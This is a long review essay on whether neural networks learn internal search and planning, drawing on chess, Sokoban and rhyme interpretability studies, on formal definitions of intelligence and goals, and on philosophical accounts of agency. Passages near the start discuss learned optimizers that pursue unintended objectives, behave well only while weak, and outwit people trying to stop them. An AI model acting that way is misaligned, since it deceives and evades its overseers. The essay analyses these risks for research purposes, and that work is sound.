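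The network's own objective matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a network that searches for ways to reach red things would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

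Hubinger and colleagues also had an argument for why training might produce search. Suppose that training can supply $P$ bits of optimization power, and that the environment consists of $N$ situations, each needing a completely different policy. Training can use the bits to work out what to do in each situation. Or it can spend $f(x)$ of them on making a network that applies $x$ bits of optimization for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

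$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. To see how this works, let $P$ be 10,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 20 situations, the best choice of $x$ is 10, which gives each situation 505 bits instead of the 500 it would get without internal search. With 200 situations, it is best to spend the whole budget on search, and each situation gets 100 bits instead of 50.

They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important is probably that every situation needs a completely different policy, since this excludes useful rules of thumb. In chess, "don't leave your queen where a pawn can take it" helps in a huge number of positions, and a network has to learn it only once. They also expected pressure to compute quickly to favour ready-made rules over search.

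A natural objection to the definition is that a network made only of such rules could be just as dangerous. Demski thinks that a system more like a thermostat or a plant might optimize powerfully for something nobody wanted, though it wouldn't deliberately plan to behave well only while it was too weak to do otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote. They say that their ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

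The objection seems right about harm in general, since viruses have killed many people without planning anything. But search helps a system deal with obstacles that its training didn't cover and its designers didn't anticipate, so search matters more for arguments in which an AI outwits people who are trying to stop it.

### Does optimizing behaviour require optimizing machinery?

The objection would be much weaker if every system that behaved like a capable optimizer searched internally. Researchers call a general version of this question the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. According to *Behavior versus structure*, this matters because agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not extend to others, while agent-like structure implies that it will. Alex Altair's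 project, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, was too short to find and prove a theorem.

A giant lookup table is the usual counterexample to the claim that an optimizer must search internally. For every possible history of observations and actions, the table lists what a skilled agent would do next. A machine that follows the table behaves exactly like the agent, but the machine does not search and contains no goal or world model.

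Such a table could hardly exist, though. If a device gets one of ten readings every minute, there are $10^{80}$ possible sequences of readings after 80 minutes, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Training that filled in the table one entry at a time would reach only a tiny fraction of them. A network that fits in a computer and copes with unfamiliar situations must use regularities in its environment. Scott Garrabrant, who posed the question in 2019, also suggested that producing the table might require an agent, in which case the structure would be in the table's history and not in the table. The conjecture could then still hold, but it would be less useful for inspecting neural networks, because they are all produced by training, which is itself a search.

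The argument from size rules out giant tables, but it doesn't show that an optimizer must search instead. A thermostat that ignores the past needs only one rule for each temperature reading, and a large collection of rules of thumb can also exploit regularities. Even when behaviour comes from something like a goal, it may not reveal which goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that an AI that pursues reward for its own sake, one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal and one with a mixture of habits could all behave in ways that training favours.

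### Look-ahead in a chess network

To find out whether a network searches, researchers study its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output. A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict something, such as a future move, from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. Researchers therefore also change some of the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

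Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a plain neural network would have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for the simpler ability to consider future moves. They used the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a human-programmed search. Without that search, the network is still rated over 2,600 on the website Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they chose about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

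In one puzzle, White should move a knight to g6. A pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations for one square with those from a run on a slightly altered board. In one of the later layers, replacing the activations for the destination of the follow-up move (h4 in this puzzle) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

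A more precise intervention set to zero just one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares. This reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe wasn't computing the moves itself.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, and considering a single future line is not search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. This is closer to the 2019 definition, but a search must also score the lines and choose between them.

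The network also doesn't always play the good moves it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and the part of the network that estimates who is winning rated the position after the correct move as better in 97% of them. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move.

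Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most games. They tested this by changing the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

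This is a problem for the claim that agent-like structure guarantees agent-like behaviour. One could reply that look-ahead is only part of the structure, and that a proper agent would also act on the result. That seems fair, but then finding a search somewhere in a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned Sokoban from reward, without a built-in model of the game. They would count the network as planning only if it formed plans, it evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influenced its actions.

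For each square, their probes predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to make the network choose the long one. In the last layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the player's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Changes taken from untrained probes worked 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, so almost any disruption to the network might have produced some of the success on the player's route. Most of the levels were also fairly simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports effects on levels that require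 long-term plans, but only with a more precise method of changing the activations.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the algorithm in a similar network. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them hold the plan. For example, a high number on a square in one grid means a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 grids, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 plan grids chosen at random.

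The plan develops in several steps:

- The network marks short stretches of path next to the boxes and targets.
- It extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
- If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

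When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that let two routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also found that the earlier probes had relied partly on grids that only correlated with the plan. Changing the grids for the player's own movement altered the player's next action as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for changes based on a probe.

They conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The network seems to search, since it generates routes, discards some and picks among the rest. It's less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. They treat the strength of the activations as something like a value for each route, but this value doesn't include the route's length, even though training penalized the network for every step. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. So the network prefers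 short routes because of how its search runs, without representing shortness as a goal. A strict reader of the 2019 definition could deny that this network is an optimizer, which makes the requirement of an explicit objective look too strong.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it isn't obvious that they plan ahead. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. If the first line ends with "fright", a model might choose "night" before it writes the rest of the second line, or it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

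Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found signs that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. Activation patterns representing possible rhymes appeared at the line break. When the researchers suppressed these patterns and added one for another word, the second line ended differently, but only if they did this at the line break. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that such explanations hold only for the prompts tested, whereas an analysis of a network's weights applies to every input.

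To plan a rhyme, a model has to choose the word early and write a line that leads up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models did this in simple cases, such as writing "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" was coming. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

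*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether pushing a model towards a different rhyme changes the earlier words in the line. The words changed more than random variation would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. This shows that the larger models can write towards a rhyme they are given, but not that they usually do so unprompted.

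Other papers from 2026 differ on how common planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models and could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break in all of them. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there. The other models might plan somewhere else, or in a way that no change at a single position would disrupt, so a negative result like this can't rule out planning.

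Even the positive results don't show that a model meets the 2019 definition, because it can settle on a rhyme without scoring alternatives against an objective. They also come from fairly small models working within hidden activations. *What's the plan?* calls this *implicit* planning, and contrasts it with *explicit* planning, which appears in the model's output. If a language-model agent writes out several plans, compares them and follows one, the text contains a search, whether or not the activations do too. So the 2019 definition may exclude the model by itself but include the model together with its notes. To test whether the agent relies on the written plan, one could edit the plan and see if the agent's actions change.

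## Can intelligence be defined without fixing a goal?

Most definitions of intelligence specify a goal for the system, and it matters how much the system's rating depends on that goal. For example, a chess engine that plays to lose can be as skilful as one that plays to win, so a definition of intelligence should rate them equally. But a test that counts games won would rate the first far below the second.

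### An average over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula. The intelligence of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

An environment $\mu$ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is the best policy and wins half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and may change the guess. The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

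$V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$. Because this total is limited to 1, Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later. The usual method shrinks each reward by a fixed percentage for every step of delay. But an agent that discounts by 5% a step has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require longer plans.

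$K(\mu)$, the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. If a test asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

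Because the formula averages over so many environments, luck in one of them has little effect on the score. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to a series of $10 notes and hands over each one if the player says yes, but shoots the player for saying yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice that saying yes earns money might survive by saying no, but would do worse than a smarter player in most other games. The formula also ranks the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial regularities outside chess.

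Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, so its intelligence is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. Agent B's scores are the reverse. The last column of the table shows each agent's intelligence if we swap the two complexities.

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Intelligence (complexities 3 and 5) | Intelligence (complexities 5 and 3) |
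|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

In the last column, B is now more than three times as intelligent as A, even though the agents and environments are the same. Switching to a different reference machine could cause this change, because a program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another.

### Who picks the reference machine?

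Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. A well-known theorem shows that changing the machine can change complexities by at most a constant number of bits, but in the example two bits were enough to cause the problem. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an unrestricted choice of reference machine can matter. It studies AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had invented earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment, initially assigns simpler ones higher probability, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent scores higher than AIXI if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

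Leike and Hutter gave AIXI a machine that makes one environment very probable. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, such as doing nothing, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI therefore follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Even if the real environment has no such penalty, AIXI never finds out, because it would have to deviate to do so. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's score on an ordinary machine can be made arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

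One can also make AIXI score badly without changing AIXI, by choosing a different reference machine for the measure. Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to the maximum reward. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a similar choice of reference machine, Leike and Hutter could bring any computable policy close to the highest possible score, including the policy of doing nothing. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

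These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody they cite has managed to define a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to pick out the machines that others can imitate most easily, but the calculation has no solution. Requiring that a short program be able to translate between the chosen machine and a standard one would still leave somebody to choose the standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. The requirement might not exclude much, either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that keeps AIXI following a given policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translating in the other direction takes a longer program, whose length depends on how complicated the policy is.

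Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate the score, because no program can find the length of the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can only test for some patterns. One could estimate the score by running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

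The formula also fixes a goal, which is to get reward. Legg and Hutter accept this "in a sense", but they don't find it very limiting, because environments can give reward for anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle. Still, the formula can underrate an agent that has a different goal. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that always tries to get as little reward as possible. It has to understand its environment as well as AIXI does, but it gets the lowest possible score. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would score badly in an environment that rewards staples, however good it was at making paperclips.

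### Learning a lot from a little

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't depend on how an agent acquired its abilities. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can score well by memorizing what AIXI would do up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly matter. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks that judging intelligence by abilities alone confuses it with its products. If a person plays chess well, you can infer that they are good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. You can't infer this about a chess program, because developers can give it as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data.

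Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{value}\times\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. Chollet measures the three quantities besides value and skill by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter measure complexity:

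- *Priors* are the share of the information in the shortest solution that the system has before it starts training.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it receives during training that is new to it. A fast learner isn't penalized for sitting through repetition.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that one would still have to supply, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that got everything right in training.

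Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short program that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. So the shortest program that fits past data isn't always the best one for handling new data, even though Chollet's theory is built on shortest programs.

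Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9, the first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. On this measure, the first is twice as intelligent, even though both are equally skilled at the task after training.

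Legg and Hutter had already decided against including efficiency in the definition, though they were thinking mainly of computing power. They said that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's main formula also ignores computing power and measures efficiency only in terms of information, but the same intuition counts against it. A system that could already do a task before training would score poorly on that task. This seems the wrong way round if you are worried about what an AI might do, since a program that came with everything it needed to break into banks would be as dangerous as one that had learned how.

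Chollet doesn't remove the goal from the definition, either. Every task includes a function that scores the system's responses, and Chollet assumes, without modelling why, that the system tries to score well. Someone also has to choose the tasks and decide how much each is worth. Chollet calls these values the "subjective frame of reference" of the definition, and recommends tasks that matter to humans if the aim is to measure human-like intelligence. These values are as much a matter of choice as Legg and Hutter's reference machine, but they are easier to see and argue about.

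### Does ARC-AGI still measure this?

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's can't be calculated in general, so he also designed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only knowledge that humans seem to have from birth, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. In 2020, the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through possible programs. By 2024, the best entry had reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

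The developers hoped that memorizing wouldn't help, because each puzzle was new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that it did. The paper is by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as in ARC's colour code. The foundation suspects that leading models have trained on so many similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose, that they hardly need to adapt to new ones.

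ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules, what the keys do or how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a fairly good human who is also new to the game. The score for each completed level is the human's number of actions divided by the player's, squared, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Harder levels count for more. The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might not finish them all.

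In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper of April. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness, which included features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context.

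These scores measure part of what Chollet defined. Actions in the game are a rough measure of experience, and a system that tries things at random will use too many. But Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and the scores don't account for priors. A model that has trained on a million similar games is not penalized for it. To limit this advantage, the foundation keeps most of the games secret and makes them unlike the public ones. This stops a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train on games of the same general type. Humans also bring years of experience to the test, so a fair comparison would have to estimate priors for both humans and models.

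The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% also raises the question of which system is being tested. In Chollet's terms, a harness is part of the system at the start, so any help it gives with these games counts as priors. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built around a few public games. On another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a specially built harness mostly measure the ingenuity of its builders. It won't accept scores on the 25 public games as evidence of progress, and has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. But outside researchers often have no other games to use. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests its system on the 183 levels of the public games because the other games aren't released for general academic use.

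People have made other complaints about the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that it doesn't count how much a model thinks between actions. In practice this can matter a lot, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The omission is consistent with the 2019 definition, though, which also left out computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also attributes the results to perception rather than planning. If that's right, a low score might mean only that a model can't see the board properly. The foundation disagrees, because a model with the right harness won with exactly the same view of the game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more general concern that the tests may measure aptitude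 for one class of puzzle.

The games were secret, so the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is probably good evidence that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar games. It is weaker evidence that they have become more efficient learners in Chollet's sense, because nobody knows how much of the rise came from relevant training.

The foundation also describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of "goal-setting", the ability to identify desirable states without instructions. But the designers have already decided what counts as winning, and the prompt tells the model that its goal is to win, so the model has to discover a goal that someone else set. A model that skilfully steered the game to some other state it found more interesting would score zero.

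### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, deliberately leave the goal open. In their 2025 book, they divide the work of intelligence into *prediction*, which is anticipating what one will observe, and *steering*, which is bringing about some outcomes instead of others. They define both by what a system does, so the stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers towards checkmate, even though their internal workings have almost nothing in common.

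A supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains why good predictors should agree. Suppose you think there's an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it's grey. If your score is the probability you gave to the right answer, reporting those probabilities honestly scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, omitting the second term.) Claiming to be certain that it's blue scores 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards overconfidence.

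The solution is to score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Honestly reporting 80% then scores about −0.72 bits on average, and claiming 90% scores about −0.79. Claiming 100% scores minus infinity, because one time in five the outcome you called impossible will happen. Other rules also reward honesty, but the logarithmic score also stays the same however you divide up the question. You get the same total for predicting the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together as for predicting one and then the other. Predictors with the same information should converge as they improve, because they are all checked against the same reality.

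Steering has no such standard, since two equally skilled generals on opposite sides can want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by which anyone who pursues outcomes efficiently acts as if they had probabilities and a utility function. The probabilities can be corrected by evidence but the utilities can't, so they conclude that making an AI more capable will tend to fix its false predictions but won't by itself make it steer where people want.

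Work on AIXI supports Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction but also complicates it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that changing an ideal predictor's reference machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, but that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts. Different goals can't explain this, because every version of AIXI has the same goal. One AIXI may do nothing because it predicts that acting would lose it all reward. Other AIXIs predict otherwise, but since it never acts, it never finds out who is right. So predictors converge only on predictions they get to check, and agents with the same goal can keep behaving differently because they check different things.

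The book's supplement names the theorem behind its definition and refers readers to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky for the mathematics of scoring, which largely answers the complaint that the definition's formal support goes uncited. But the theorem covers only behaviour, so it may not be enough to support the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that real AIs don't have separate parts for predicting and steering. Good prediction often requires steering, for example to design an experiment and to change the plan when its magnets turn out to be too weak.

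A more serious complaint is that the definition assumes the conclusion. If "intelligent" means good at reaching any destination, an intelligent system can by definition have a terrible one. Müller and Cannon made a similar point when they distinguished instrumental from general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that readers may use the word differently elsewhere, and that what matters is their claims about artificial prediction and steering. This is fair, since a definition can't make a powerful system safe or dangerous, and someone who prefers to call such a system "unwise" should still worry about it. But the definition doesn't show that training will produce systems with bad destinations, or that better prediction will leave a system's destination unchanged, so those claims need separate evidence.

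### A checklist of human abilities

Another approach is to list what people can do and see how much of it a machine can match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' leading account of human mental abilities. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, and several kinds of memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

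A profile of ten scores shows what a system lacks, which a single number from Legg and Hutter's formula would not. The total is harder to interpret, because a system could reach 90% without being able to form lasting memories, and a person who couldn't form them would need constant help in most jobs.

Legg and Hutter had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, that an agent is intelligent if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. Such tests are designed on the assumption that the test taker isn't just a collection of programs for answering test questions, which is safe for people and even apes, but not for computers. Chollet adds that intelligence tests rely on unstated prior knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares several families of definitions and finds that those based on psychological testing don't settle whether doing tasks on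 request is enough for general intelligence. A system could presumably pass every item on the list without ever starting a task on its own.

### Can anyone measure capability apart from goals?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that you can't judge how well someone steers unless you know the destination. For example, ending up with a pineapple pizza means Alice has steered badly if she hates pineapple, but Bob has steered well if he loves it.

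One way round this is to rate systems by how well they acquire things that nearly every goal requires. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to make staples would both benefit from energy, materials and knowledge of physics, so this measure wouldn't penalise the first for making no staples. But it favours ambitious, long-term goals, so it would partly measure a system's goals. A system whose goal was to destroy itself as soon as possible would gather very little, however cleverly it pursued that goal, and an impatient system would gather less than a patient one.

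Another way is to change a system's goal and see if its skill survives. This works for the chess engine, whose scoring function is separate from its search. It may not work for a system that has learned a value for every situation. Suppose a robot can enter a room it values at 5 or a yard it values at 6. It values the room at 5 because the best thing inside is a shelf worth 5. If you raise the shelf's value to 8 and change nothing else, the robot will still go to the yard. To give it the new goal, you would have to correct the value of every situation that leads to the shelf, and the robot might need to learn these values again from experience. How easily you can separate a system's capability from its goal depends on how the system works inside.

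Test results are harder to interpret when we don't know a system's goal. A student who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false test must know the answers, and a version of AIXI that minimized reward would likewise reveal its ability by scoring far below chance. But a capable system with a goal unrelated to the test would look incompetent.

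## Is agency a property of a system or of the way we describe it?

Before you can judge how well a system pursues its goals, you have to decide that it has goals. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or just a term people ascribe to them. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have given different answers, and they disagree even about whether thermostats and trees are agents.

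### Actions that beliefs and desires cause

For the philosopher Donald Davidson, an action is an event that is caused by the agent's beliefs and desires and makes sense given them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) build on this account in *Active Inference*. They give the example of turning on the light because you want to eat and believe that the fridge is in the kitchen. You might also want to annoy a flatmate who is trying to sleep, but if this wish had no influence on you, it isn't why you turned on the light. The desire must also cause the event in the right way. If you want to drop a vase, and the thought shocks you so much that the vase slips from your hands, you haven't acted, even though your desire caused the fall.

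On this account, whether something is an agent depends on what happens inside it. A tree bends towards the light because a growth hormone builds up on its shaded side, and no part of this process is obviously a belief about where the light is or a desire to reach it. The thermostat fits somewhat better, because its reading resembles a belief, its dial setting resembles a desire, and together they cause it to switch the heater on. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs has to explain what else a belief requires.

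For a language-model agent, the question is whether it contains states that work like beliefs and desires and cause its behavior. Its own explanations can't settle this, because the reasons it writes down may not be what caused its behavior. The interventions on chess and Sokoban networks are the right kind of evidence, but so far they have provided clearer evidence of plans than of anything like a desire.

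Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out a limit of this approach. Philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. We can use Davidson's account to identify what a sponge larva lacks when it swims towards the light, but not what it has that a drifting grain of sand doesn't.

### Dennett's three stances

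Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from the outside, with three strategies for predicting what a thing will do:

- The *physical stance* uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- The *design stance* assumes that the thing will do what it's designed to do. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has springs or chips inside, but not after someone has pumped it full of liquid helium.
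- The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if the beliefs are true.

Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. This does not make everything a believer, because he excludes cases where the stance tells us nothing new. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. The stance tells us much more about a chess player, because it usually narrows many legal moves to about half a dozen reasonable ones.

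One objection is that a thermostat would then have beliefs for a householder but not for an engineer who understands the mechanism. Dennett replies that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market, and if the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern, however good their predictions are.

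This is a strong reply, because what would have happened otherwise doesn't depend on who is watching. But it doesn't establish that there is only one correct description. Dennett accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person's behavior about equally well, and that sometimes no fact determines which set the person has. He also leaves open whether the brain contains separate parts corresponding to separate beliefs. Davidson's account needs internal causes of some kind, whereas Dennett's real patterns would exist even if the machinery producing them looked nothing like beliefs.

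Dennett grants the thermostat a handful of beliefs, but says they are barely about anything, because the same internal states would regulate the water level if you connected it to a water tank. As you gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it could do fewer and fewer other jobs without changing internally. A language-model agent is much further along this scale. If you moved one from working on a company's website to working on its payroll, it would need a good deal of new information to work properly, and it would probably take that information in.

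Dennett also applies the intentional stance to trees, and advises gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". The design stance would lead to the same advice. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that talk of wanting is worthwhile when no single mechanism already explains the same range of behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no one chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, whereas one mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. A tree falls in between, since it bends towards light and regrows from a stump by different mechanisms. A language-model agent easily meets the test if it searches the web, writes code and asks for help, all to finish the same task.

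### Norms of a system's own

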